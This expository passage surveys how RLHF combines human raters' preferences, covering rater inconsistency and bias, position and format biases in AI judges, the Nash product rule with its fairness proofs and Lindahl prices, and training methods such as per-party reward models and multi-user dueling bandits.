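Many RLHF developers ask raters how much better one answer is, but discard that information by reducing each reply to a win, a loss or a tie before fitting the reward model. When Kagrecha and colleagues changed the target to the share of people preferring each side, their network needed 29% fewer raters on a five-point scale. In their worked example with 10,000 questions, the total number of ratings falls by only 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000, because the network also needs training data. They did not train a language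 model on the result.

The gain depends partly on a stable pool of raters. The network learns how particular raters behave, so when someone new joins, the developer has to collect enough of their ratings to learn whether they are harsh or generous. Averaging doesn't require this history, but a harsh newcomer's low scores then look like a drop in the population's opinion.

### The same raters on another day

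Labels can also change when the raters stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, although with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

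Nearly a third of the choices changed even though the people, answers and instructions were the same. Part of the disagreement between two experts, or between experts and crowdworkers, presumably comes from this same inconsistency. If the changes are random, they average out over enough labels.

The errors of inconsistent raters may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used two public datasets to measure how consistently each rater answered similar prompts. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only added noise, removing them should have left the averages about the same, so their errors seem to lean in one direction. These raters may also hold different opinions from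 the others, in which case the filter silently removed a viewpoint. Either way, a developer who filters for quality changes the composition of the pool.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one reason raters' errors might be biased in the same direction. Raters who spend long periods reading distressing material under pressure may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents this hypothesis and a method for auditing it, but reports no data.

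For example, if 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to prefer a comforting answer, the share of labels favouring that answer rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. An even split becomes 53–47, and the reward gap that best fits the labels goes from 0 to 0.12. With β at 20 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the comforting answer would rise from 50% of responses to 92%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not change the 3-point shift.

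Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The values for strain, its effect and the correlation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in RLHF. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. The proposed pilot would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the audit measures emotional style reliably, but not whether strained raters caused any difference.

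### Changed instructions

New instructions can change labels even if the raters stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older psychology and survey research, which found that people choose differently when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers. Some people choose A over B when asked to pick one, yet give B the higher score when asked to rate each. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, so a revised guideline could change the labels without changing anybody's values.

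This evidence comes from surveys and laboratory choices. A direct test would have the same raters label the same answers under the old and new guidelines. Ali and colleagues compared rating scales, but their raters all used five points, which the researchers merged afterwards. Their experiment therefore measured the effect of losing detail, not how people respond to a different question.

A developer could separate the three causes by periodically asking existing raters to relabel a fixed set of comparisons. If their labels stay stable while new raters' labels differ, the new raters are the cause. If existing raters' labels jump when a guideline changes, the guideline is the likely cause. Gradual drift under unchanged guidelines would suggest that the raters themselves have changed. This works only if the developer records who gave each label and when.

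### AI judges as raters

Studies that ask which people AI judges agree with are less encouraging than the early comparisons of AI and human feedback.

*Whose Gold?* had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each. On the items where a judge gave a consistent verdict, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all items, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 points. Replacing experts with one of these judges would therefore shift the labels slightly toward crowdworkers' preferences. The cause is unknown, but one untested possibility is that developers had trained the judges on crowdworkers' preferences.

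The judges' labels also depended heavily on how the question was presented. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 24% to 45% of verdicts. When only the required output format changed, one judge gave the same label on 47.2% of 500 items, and nearly all the reversals favoured the answer shown second. These effects are much larger than the judges' lean towards the crowd.

AI judges can also misjudge individuals in a consistent direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to a user's stored information predicted that user's choice 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%, not far above always guessing the more common choice. The judges picked the personalised answer much more often than users did. Under ordinary instructions for using personal information, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one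 in 41.9%. A small model trained on other users' judgements was 72.8% accurate on comparisons with a clear preference. People repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that an AI judge's leanings can also pass to the models it helps train, even if those models never learn from the original raters. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not average these leanings out, because every label shares them. Under pooled training, influence depends on the number of labels, so a judge that labels a million comparisons can outweigh every human in the pool.

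## How the Nash product combines raters

Pooled training weights raters by how many labels they supply and ignores how much they care. The Nash product rule instead starts from each rater's utilities, which we assume the developer knows and are never negative. The whole rule also depends on the assumption that zero is a sensible baseline for every rater.

### The rule and its optimality condition

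Write u_i(y) for rater i's utility from response y, and u_i(π) for the average utility that the rater gets from policy π. The rule picks the policy with the largest value of

Σ w_i · log u_i(π), summed over all raters i

where w_i is rater i's weight. If the weights are equal, this is the policy with the largest product of utilities. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, study the rule for donors who pool their money and divide it among charities, and they weight each donor by the amount given. A developer could use the weights to correct a pool that has too many raters of one kind. The rule leaves open whose labels to pay for, which *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats as a welfare problem of its own.

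Results about public budgets apply to AI training because a budget split and a policy are both lists of shares that add up to one. Probability placed on a response benefits everyone who likes that response, just as money spent on a park benefits everyone who likes the park.

Let there be n raters, each with a weight of 1. Take the best policy π and move a small share ε of its probability to some response y, reducing everything else in proportion. Rater i's utility changes from u_i(π) to (1 − ε)·u_i(π) + ε·u_i(y), so its logarithm changes by about ε·(u_i(y)/u_i(π) − 1). Added up over the raters, the change is ε times [Σ u_i(y)/u_i(π) − n]. This can't be positive, because π is already the best policy. So every response y satisfies

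Σ u_i(y) / u_i(π) ≤ n

The two sides are equal for responses that the policy uses. If we average the left side over π's responses, weighted by their probabilities, each rater contributes u_i(π)/u_i(π) = 1, so the average is n. Since the left side never exceeds n, it must equal n for every response that π uses. The condition is also sufficient because the sum of logs is a concave function, so if no small shift improves a policy, no large one does.

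Under this condition, each rater's utilities have a weight of 1/u_i(π), so a rater whose current utility is 0.2 has a weight of 5 and a rater whose current utility is 0.8 has a weight of 1.25. A gain of 0.01 for the worse-off rater therefore counts four times as much as the same gain for the other. The developer does not set these weights in advance, because they change with each rater's utility. A rater's weight falls as their utility rises and grows without limit as it approaches zero, so the rule never leaves a rater with zero utility if they value at least one response.

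### Two raters and a compromise

Suppose two raters assign these utilities to three responses:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the model always gives C, each rater gets 0.6 and the product is 0.36. An even mix of A and B gives each rater 0.5 and a product of 0.25. No other policy beats "always C", because it meets the optimality condition. Its sum of ratios is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for both A and B and 2 for C, so none exceeds the number of raters, which is 2.

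If C is worth only 0.4 to both raters, it gives a product of 0.16, while the even mix still gives 0.25. Under the even mix, the sum of ratios is 2 each for A and B and 1.6 for C, so the rule leaves C out. The rule switches to C once C is worth more than 0.5 to both raters. A third rater adds a term to every sum and raises the limit from 2 to 3, which can be enough to make the rule drop the compromise.

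The raters' rankings are the same in both cases, so comparisons alone could not tell the developer which policy to choose.

The utilitarian rule also picks C when C is worth 0.6. When C is worth 0.4, A, B and every mix of the two each have a total of 1, so the rule would accept a model that always gives A and leaves rater 2 with nothing.

In an example from Brandl and colleagues, the three rules each give a different result. Rater 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, while rater 2 values A at 1 and B at 3. The table also shows the results if rater 2 uses a scale three times as coarse, scoring A at ⅓ and B at 1.

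| Rater 2's scores | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 3 | always B | always A | 75% A, 25% B |
| A = ⅓, B = 1 | always A | 60% A, 40% B | 75% A, 25% B |

Rater 2's opinion is the same in both rows, but the utilitarian rule's choice reverses. The Nash product's choice doesn't change because multiplying a rater's scores by a constant k adds log k to the sum of log scores for every policy. This is useful when raters use a rating scale differently, but it also means that a strong preference and a weak one that a rater has stretched over the same range have the same effect.

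### Fair shares for raters and groups

The Nash product is efficient. If another policy gave one rater more and nobody less, it would have a larger sum of logs, so the rule would have chosen it. Letting each rater dictate the response an equal share of the time is not efficient in this sense. In the example where C is worth 0.6, raters 1 and 2 would each pick their favourite half the time and get 0.5 on average, but C would give them both 0.6. This matters because Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, for choices between two options, pooled training has the same average effect as this kind of lottery.

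The optimality condition also yields a minimum for each rater. None of the ratios in the sum is negative, so each is at most n by itself, and therefore

u_i(π) ≥ u_i(y) / n for every response y

With n raters, each rater gets at least 1/n of the utility of their favourite response. In a pool of 1,000 raters that is only 0.1%, so the guarantee for groups matters more. If s raters have the same utilities, they contribute s identical ratios, and each of them gets at least s/n of the utility of their favourite response. In the same pool, 100 such raters would each get at least 10%. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) call this property unanimous fair share in *Fair mixing*.

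Most groups of raters agree on only some responses. Aziz and colleagues consider raters who either like or dislike each response, with utilities of 1 and 0. If s raters all like some response y, their ratios for y are 1/u_i(π), which sum to at most n. The average of these reciprocals is then at most n/s, so the group's average utility is at least s/n, a guarantee called average fair share.

In an example with four raters, one likes A and B, one likes A and C, one likes B and C, and one likes only C. The Nash product gives A and B about 18% each and C about 64%. The two raters who like A make up half the pool, and their average utility is 0.59, above the 0.5 that average fair share guarantees them. The rater who likes A and B gets only 0.36, which is possible because the guarantee applies to the group's average, not to each member.

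The core is a more general guarantee that applies to groups with any mix of opinions. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) defines it for city budgets. Suppose any group of s of the n residents could take s/n of the budget and spend it alone. An allocation is in the core if no group could use its share to make all its members better off than they are under that allocation.

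The Nash product meets this test, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose everyone in a group of s raters would prefer some policy σ to π, even if σ applied only s/n of the time and they got nothing otherwise. Then each member's ratio u_i(σ)/u_i(π) would be greater than n/s, and the s ratios would add up to more than n. But the optimality condition limits the sum to n for every response, and so for every mixture of responses, which means no such group exists.

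Fain and colleagues use small examples to show how other rules fail the test. If 51 raters like only A and 49 like only B, majority rule always gives A. The 49 would object because they could use their share to get B 49% of the time. If 99 raters like only A and one likes only B, the egalitarian rule gives each response half the time. The 99 would object because they could use their share to get A 99% of the time. The Nash product splits the probability between A and B 51–49 in the first pool and 99–1 in the second.

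This proportionality depends on the logarithm. If a rule maximises a sum of f(u_i(π)) for some smooth function f, and the pool is made up of several groups that each like only one response, then proportionality requires that a group with a fraction x of the raters get its response a fraction x of the time. At the best policy, moving probability between groups brings no gain, so x·f′(x) must be the same for every group, whatever the groups' sizes. Only the logarithm, up to a constant and a scale, meets this condition. Brandl and colleagues credit the result to a 2002 paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong.

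All these proofs assume that a rater's utility is an average over responses. Some raters may care about the mix itself, such as someone who wants a model to draw its examples from several countries. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) defines such a rater's utility as the smallest ratio of any option's actual share to the rater's ideal share for it. With these utilities, the Nash product is the only rule that meets a core condition and never rewards a group for misreporting.

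### Personal prices and individual contributions

In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl proposed that people pay personalised taxes for public services. In 1970 Duncan Foley turned this idea into an equilibrium of an imaginary market and proved that the equilibrium outcome always lies in the core. Fain and colleagues later showed that, for average utilities like those here, the Nash product gives exactly this outcome.

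In this market every rater has an imaginary budget of 1/n and faces personal prices for probability on each response. Two things must hold in a Lindahl equilibrium. Given their own prices and budget, all raters want the same policy. And the prices that raters face for a response add up to 1 if the policy uses it, and to no more than 1 otherwise. The optimality condition supplies suitable prices:

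price of y for rater i = u_i(y) / (n · u_i(π))

The condition guarantees that these prices add up correctly. A policy σ costs rater i u_i(σ)/(n·u_i(π)), so a budget of 1/n buys a utility of at most u_i(π). Since π already provides that utility, no rater prefers another policy within their budget.

In the example where C is worth 0.6, rater 1 has a budget of 0.5 and faces prices of 0.83 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. That budget covers either C all the time or A 60% of the time, and each is worth 0.6 to rater 1. Rater 2 faces the same prices with A and B swapped. The two raters' prices for C add up to 1, which covers its cost, but their prices for A add up to only 0.83, which does not. The payments are hypothetical, and the prices only explain why no rater could use an equal share of influence to get something better.

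A rater's contribution to a response is their price for it multiplied by its probability. Each rater's contributions add up to 1/n, and the contributions to each response add up to its probability. Raters contribute nothing to responses that are worth zero to them. Brandl and colleagues call a policy that can be divided this way decomposable. In their example with 75% A and 25% B, each rater controls 50 percentage points. Rater 1 puts all 50 on A. Rater 2 gets half of their utility from A and half from B, so they put 25 points on each.

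A developer could use this breakdown to show raters where their share of influence went. The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because any utility above zero counts as acceptance, so a rater's whole contribution can go to a response they score at 0.01. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can always restrict contributions to raters' favourites. The compromise C shows why, since each rater's contribution goes to C although each prefers something else.

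The link to Lindahl's market no longer holds if the developer limits how often the model may give some responses. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, study such limits for public projects that can use only a limited amount of money. Suppose the model may give A at most half the time. Rater 1 likes A and B, rater 2 likes A and C, and rater 3 likes only D. Maximizing the Nash product gives A and D half the time each, so every rater gets 0.5. But raters 1 and 2 make up two-thirds of the pool, and with two-thirds of the probability they could have A half the time and B and C a twelfth of the time each, which would give them both about 0.58.

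The rule treats A as a benefit that raters 1 and 2 already have, so it compensates rater 3 with more than a third of the probability. The result is no longer proportional, though some people will find it fair. Kroer and Peters give a different optimisation problem whose solution is a Lindahl equilibrium even with caps, so it keeps the core guarantee.

### Computing the policy

The optimality condition leads to a simple algorithm. Start with a policy that gives every response some probability. In each round, every rater redistributes their 1/n share over the responses in proportion to the utility they currently get from each. The new probability of a response is

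π_new(y) = π(y) · (1/n) · Σ u_i(y) / u_i(π)

A response becomes more likely if its sum of ratios is above n and less likely if the sum is below n. The process settles when the sum equals n for every response that still has a nonzero probability.

In the two-rater example, each response starts with a probability of one third. When C is worth 0.6, each round multiplies the ratio of C's probability to A's by 1.2, so C's probability rises from 33% to 76% after ten rounds and 95% after twenty. When C is worth 0.4, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.8, and C's probability falls to 5% after ten rounds.

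Thomas Cover published this procedure in 1984 as a way to choose stock portfolios, where maximising the average logarithm of returns gives the fastest long-run growth. Brandl and colleagues prove that the product of utilities never falls from one round to the next and that it approaches its maximum. A developer can also tell when to stop without knowing the best policy, because the average log utility is below its maximum by at most the logarithm of the largest value of (1/n)·Σ u_i(y)/u_i(π) over all y. After ten rounds in the example with the good compromise, that bound is about 0.04, so each rater's utility is within about 4% of its final value.

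Kroer and Peters showed that the error shrinks in proportion to log(m)/t, where m is the number of responses and t the number of rounds. Going from a thousand responses to a million only doubles the number of rounds needed to reach the same error. The procedure still requires a complete list of responses and every rater's utility for each, and nobody can list everything a language model might write. Wojtowicz and colleagues work with the set of effects that a model can have on each person's welfare. Maximising total utility is a linear problem over that set, and developers can substitute other social objectives.

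The rule is harder to explain than to compute. With four raters, the exact probability of A is (7 − √17)/16. In *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) point out that even experts often struggle to check such results by hand, and that an option's share can fall when one more voter approves of it. Irrational probabilities are harmless in a model that already picks its answers at random. The falling share is more worrying, because a rater coming to like a response could make it rarer.

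Their simpler alternative gives each voter an equal share. The option with the most supporters receives all of their shares, and the process repeats among the remaining voters. With the four raters, C receives 75% from its three supporters, and the remaining rater's 25% goes to A or B. That rater would have got 36% under the Nash product. The simpler method guarantees at least half of average fair share, but it can choose a policy that every voter likes less than some other policy.

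### Which compromises people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people agree with the Nash product. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three proposals from an imagined local health department, each with a stated benefit for three equally large groups. The benefits were money off a medical visit, fewer days of waiting, shorter journeys or extra years of life. In one scenario, a proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger total, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

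The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test of reading the charts. Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who saw either a bar chart whose areas represented totals, boxes whose volumes represented products, both, or only the numbers. The table shows how often participants agreed with each rule when the two rules disagreed. Random guessing would produce 33%.

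| Charts shown | Nash product's choice | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|
| Areas (totals) | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes (products) | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the Nash product, since support for it was highest among those who saw only the chart of totals. Many people who saw no chart may have been guessing. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 42% of the answers given without a chart matched it, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions.

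The result is weaker evidence for multiplication than it looks. All the benefits in these scenarios were 1, 51 or 101, and with those numbers the utilitarian choice can differ from the Nash choice only if it leaves some group with 1. Participants may simply have objected to a group getting almost nothing. But they still preferred the Nash choice when Moore and colleagues drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101. They also preferred it to the choice that maximises the lowest benefit, so concern for the worst-off group cannot be the whole explanation.

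The team also tested a utilitarian sum with a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules disagreed, but at penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3 the rules never disagreed, so the data fit a mildly inequality-averse utilitarian rule just as well. Asking participants for a "compromise" may also have encouraged them to look for balance, and none of them had anything at stake.

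The more often the rules disagree, the more the choice of rule matters. Moore and colleagues found disagreement in 17% of their random scenarios, but in only 3 of 291 cases from a dataset of social judgements and 89 of 12,600 from a study of self-driving car dilemmas. All of these cases were choices among a few fixed options. When a policy can also mix responses, the rules usually disagree, as they do for the 51 raters who like only A and the 49 who like only B.

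### The case for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules

John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem supports adding up utilities, also defended the utilitarian rule with a thought experiment. Someone chooses a policy without knowing which rater they will be, with an equal chance of being each. A rational person would choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which here is the average utility over all raters.

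Harsanyi's theorem also requires society to rank lotteries consistently, which the Nash product does not do. In the two-rater example, "always A" and "always B" both have a product of zero, so the rule ranks them equally. Yet it ranks a coin toss between them above both. To a utilitarian this makes no sense, because the toss can only lead to A or B. Defenders of the Nash product reply that the toss gives each rater a fair chance, which choosing A or B outright does not. This reply is more convincing when a model answers the same kind of question thousands of times, so that each rater gets their preferred answer about half the time, than when someone needs an answer only once.

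Utilitarians also object that the Nash product discards information about intensity. Suppose rater 1 gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, while rater 2 gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.1. The Nash product splits the probability evenly, for an expected total value of 0.55, although always giving A would produce 1. If A is advice that rater 1 urgently needs and B is a matter of style, the even split seems wrong. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer maximizing the sum for a related reason, arguing that the Nash product is too conservative. The intensity objection depends on one person's 1 and another's 0.1 being on the same scale. If they aren't, maximizing the sum gives the most influence to whoever uses the largest numbers.

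The Nash product often gives up only a modest amount of total utility. Aziz and colleagues simulated pools of 3 to 20 raters with random likes and dislikes over 3 to 20 options. The Nash product reached 88% to 98% of the maximum total on average, depending on the numbers of raters and options, and 70% in the worst single case. Fain and colleagues found that the core outcomes matched those with the highest total utility on real votes from a participatory budgeting platform.

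The philosopher John Rawls used the same thought experiment as Harsanyi but concluded that people would protect the worst-off position, since they might end up in it. Moore and colleagues review earlier experiments in which participants preferred the highest total to the highest minimum.

The egalitarian rule is more attractive when everyone needs some minimum. Aziz and colleagues give the example of a club offering essential training, where each member should be able to attend enough sessions however few others share their timetable. A developer might similarly want to guarantee enough answers that people with limited literacy can understand. The leximin version of the rule treats a group with identical preferences like a single person. That would suit a developer who has many raters of one kind only because they were easy to hire. But in a pool of 100, one rater with an unusual taste can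 get as much of the model's behaviour as the other 99 combined.

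## Training a model on a Nash or proportional objective

The guarantees of the Nash product assume that the developer knows every rater's utilities. Ordinary pipelines pool comparisons and lose track of which labels came from the same person and how strongly that person felt, and the rule depends on both. Some training methods try to keep or recover this information, and others work without it. The methods differ considerably in how much work it takes to add a new rater.

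### What one comparison per rater leaves out

A developer pays 1,000 raters to compare answers A and B once each, and 500 of them choose A. At least two very different pools could produce this result. In an indifferent pool, every rater values both answers at 1.7 and picks at random. In a split pool, half the raters value A at 3.2 and B at 0.2, and the other half value A at 0.2 and B at 3.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values one answer 3 points above the other picks it 95% of the time, so the split pool also chooses A about half the time.

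A model that always gives A makes no rater worse off if the pool is indifferent, but it leaves half the raters with a utility of 0.2 if the pool is split. For two opposed raters, the product of utilities is 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 when the model always gives A, compared with 1.7 × 1.7 = 2.89 when it gives each answer half the time. The utilitarian rule avoids the problem because every policy has an average utility of 1.7 in both pools.

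*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two populations split the same way on every question, their anonymous comparisons follow the same distribution, so collecting more of these comparisons does not help a developer tell the populations apart.

A second comparison from each rater does help. If everyone judges A and B twice, raters in the indifferent pool choose the same answer both times in 50% of cases, compared with 91% in the split pool. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version for raters whose utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary by rater. One comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to identify how widely utilities are spread. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 raises the chance of choosing A above one half by as much as a gap of −3 lowers it, so opposed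 raters cancel out. Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore the spread. A single graded comparison, in which the rater also reports how much better one answer is, does this too.

The Nash product treats raters alike, so it depends only on the distribution of their utilities. Raters need no identification beyond an anonymous code that links each person's labels. The other conditions are harder to meet. The proof covers only what could be learned from unlimited data, the features have to be the right ones, and a rater's second choice must not be influenced by the first. A rater who remembers choosing A will probably choose it again, which would make a pool of indifferent raters look divided. Asking each rater about two different pairs reduces this risk, and the shared features connect the two choices.

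Without such structure, no method can reliably learn even the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Their proof makes a population look more and more like an indifferent one without changing which answer has the higher average utility. For example, if 1% of raters prefer A by 50 and the rest are indifferent, the average utility gap is 0.5 but only 50.5% of labels favour A. If 0.1% prefer A by 500, the gap is the same but the share falls to 50.05%.

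Most labels can also favour the option with lower average utility. If 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer B by 4, about 52% of labels favour A, although average utility is 0.5 higher for B. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore counts repeated comparisons by one person on one task separately from comparisons by new people.

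Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much the utility gap varies across raters, and they use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. For the pools above, their formula gives a variance of 0 for the indifferent pool and about 3.3 for the split one, whose true variance is 9. The second estimate is too low because the formula approximates the sigmoid curve with a straight line, but the formula still distinguishes the two pools.

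They also looked for a training loss that finds the right policy exactly, given one label from every type of rater on every pair. The loss they found uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that with more than three types every such loss must discard the rest. With five types that are all indifferent, it would use one pair in sixteen. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of direct preference optimisation from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew labels until the types agreed, which real raters would not do.

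All of this work aims at average utility. Shirali and colleagues show that comparisons alone are not enough to optimize the Nash product, because they don't determine the zero point of a rater's utility. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type of rater and combining the models afterwards. The same design can be used for the Nash product if the developer fixes a zero point in advance.

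### A separate reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues take this route. They assume that the developer knows which party (one rater or a like-minded group) gave each comparison. Party m's reward for answer y is

r_m(y) = θ_m · φ(y) + C

where φ(y) is a list of d known features, θ_m is the party's weights on them, and C is a constant that keeps every policy's value above zero. The choice of C can change which policy wins. The parties' weights all lie in a much smaller space of k dimensions. For example, thousands of features might reduce to a handful that raters care about, such as detail, warmth and caution, which each party weighs differently.

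The algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit all the parties' rewards together. Each comparison counts only towards the reward of the party that made it, but every comparison helps to locate the k shared dimensions.
2. Draw a confidence set around each party's estimated weights. It contains all the weights that the party's comparisons leave plausible, so it is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide elsewhere.
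3. Give each candidate policy a cautious value for each party, which is the lowest value that any weights in the confidence set would produce.
4. Choose the policy with the largest product of cautious values.

A policy can look good merely because there is little data about it, so the algorithm compares policies using the lowest plausible value for each party. Suppose policy P has estimated values of 4 and 4 for two parties, each accurate to within 0.2. Policy Q has estimates of 5 and 4, but the 5 could be off by 2, while the 4 is accurate to within 0.2. Q has the larger product of estimates, 20 against 16. With the lowest plausible values, the product is 3.8 × 3.8, or about 14.4, for P and 3 × 3.8 = 11.4 for Q, so the algorithm picks P.

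Zhong and colleagues bound how far the chosen policy's Nash value, taken as the geometric mean of the parties' utilities, can fall below the best possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C* · √( (1/n) · [ k² + d·k²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ) ] )

Here n is the number of comparisons per party and M is the number of parties. C* is small when the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the best policy gives. Quadrupling the comparisons per party halves the bound. The middle term is the error from estimating the shared dimensions, and it shrinks as more parties join. The k² term does not, so each party still has to supply enough comparisons of its own.

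If the three terms in the bound have equal hidden constants, and d = 24, k = 3, M = 24 and δ = 0.05, then doubling the number of parties lowers the bound by about 17%. Under the same assumptions, adding one party who cares about a fourth dimension that nobody else cares about raises the bound by about 27%. The proof also requires the parties to cover all k dimensions reasonably evenly, which is harder to meet when only one party cares about the new dimension.

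The utilitarian version replaces the product in the last step with the average, and the egalitarian version replaces it with the minimum. Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for both. In theory, no rule is harder to learn than the others, but the rules could still differ in practice because the bounds are upper limits with unknown constants. Zhong and colleagues also prove that on the hardest problems no algorithm can have a shortfall of lower order than C*·√(k/n).

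Unlike the Nash product of the previous section, this algorithm is restricted to deterministic policies, which give one fixed answer to each prompt. Such a model cannot split 51–49 between two answers to the same question, so it can balance the parties only by favouring different ones on different prompts. The fair-share guarantees depend on mixing answers, so they do not carry over.

Their simulation shows this kind of balancing. It has 24 parties in three equal groups, three prompts, and nine answers to each prompt. Each group has a different favourite answer, and a fourth answer is a compromise. The table gives each group's average utility, calculated from the simulation's true rewards.

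| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's favourite on one prompt | 9.33 | 9.25 | 9.08 |
| Compromise on all three prompts | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 |
| Group 1's favourite on all three prompts | 11.83 | 8.08 | 7.92 |

Taking turns has the largest Nash product, while the utilitarian rule would always choose group 1's favourite. With enough data, pooled training settles on the compromise, because the compromise wins 84% of its comparisons with a common reference answer and each favourite wins only 74%. Pooling therefore never reaches the best Nash policy. Zhong and colleagues found a gap between the two at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The gap is small in this example, since no group gains more than 0.08 from the Nash policy.

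Learning the shared dimensions mattered more. With 150 comparisons per party, the average error in the parties' weights was 0.399 for the joint fit and 0.622 for separate fits. With 3,000 comparisons per party, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

A second simulation shows why it is useful to record who gave each label. Two parties compare three answers, and party 2 supplies twice as many labels. If the parties have equal weight, the first answer beats the second by 51% to 49%. If the labels are pooled, the second answer wins with 56%.

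### Learning favourites while the system runs

Zhong and colleagues train on a fixed dataset. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a system that learns while people use it. In each round the system shows all raters two options, and each rater says which they prefer. The goal is to find a good mix of options and to avoid showing bad ones during learning.

One approach assumes that each rater has a favourite option that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's utility is twice the probability that the rater picks it over their favourite. The favourite scores 1, an option that beats it 30% of the time scores 0.6, and an option that never beats it scores 0. This gives each rater's utilities a scale and a zero without asking for numerical ratings.

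The cost of learning is called regret, which here means the total shortfall in the product of scores compared with the best mix, added up over all rounds. For ordinary dueling bandits with one set of preferences, the regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Ahmed and Ghasemi proved that with the Nash product it must grow at least in proportion to

T^(2/3) · min(K, D)^(1/3)

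in the worst case, where K is the number of options and D the number of raters. To learn how much one rater likes the other options, the system has to show that rater's favourite. If the others can't stand it, the product for that round collapses.

Both algorithms match the T^(2/3) growth, apart from logarithmic factors. They begin with a tournament that finds each rater's favourite. One algorithm then compares every option with every favourite a set number of times, computes the best mix and keeps it. The other keeps making these comparisons at a decreasing rate and updates the mix as it goes. At this rate of growth, the average loss per round halves when the system runs eight times as long.

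The table gives results from a simulation with ten raters and ten options. Utilities are totals over all rounds, and the utilitarian row shows the better result from two variants on each measure.

| Method | Regret | Worst-off rater | Average rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, then commit | 202 | 70,546 | 110,179 |
| Nash product, continued exploration | 216 | 71,798 | 109,633 |
| Utilitarian | 405 | 47,101 | 113,473 |
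| Favourite of a random rater | 577 | 73,568 | 100,076 |

The first Nash algorithm gives the worst-off rater about 50% more utility than the utilitarian method does, but lowers average utility by about 3%. Picking a random rater each round and showing their favourite is slightly better still for the worst-off rater, but lowers the average by another 9%.

Ahmed and Ghasemi also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, whom they sorted into five or ten clusters, treating each cluster as one rater. The Nash algorithms had the lowest regret in both cases. With ten clusters, the random-favourite method again gave the worst-off slightly better results. They adjusted every near-tie in the data to at least 60–40, which makes favourites easier to find than they would be among real raters.

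### Grouping similar raters

A developer with too few labels to estimate each rater's preferences can sort raters into a few groups and learn one reward per group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do this for robots, where safety regulators might have to approve every separate policy. Their method, PREC, produces one policy per group. It does not maximise a Nash product, but they use the Nash product to evaluate the result.

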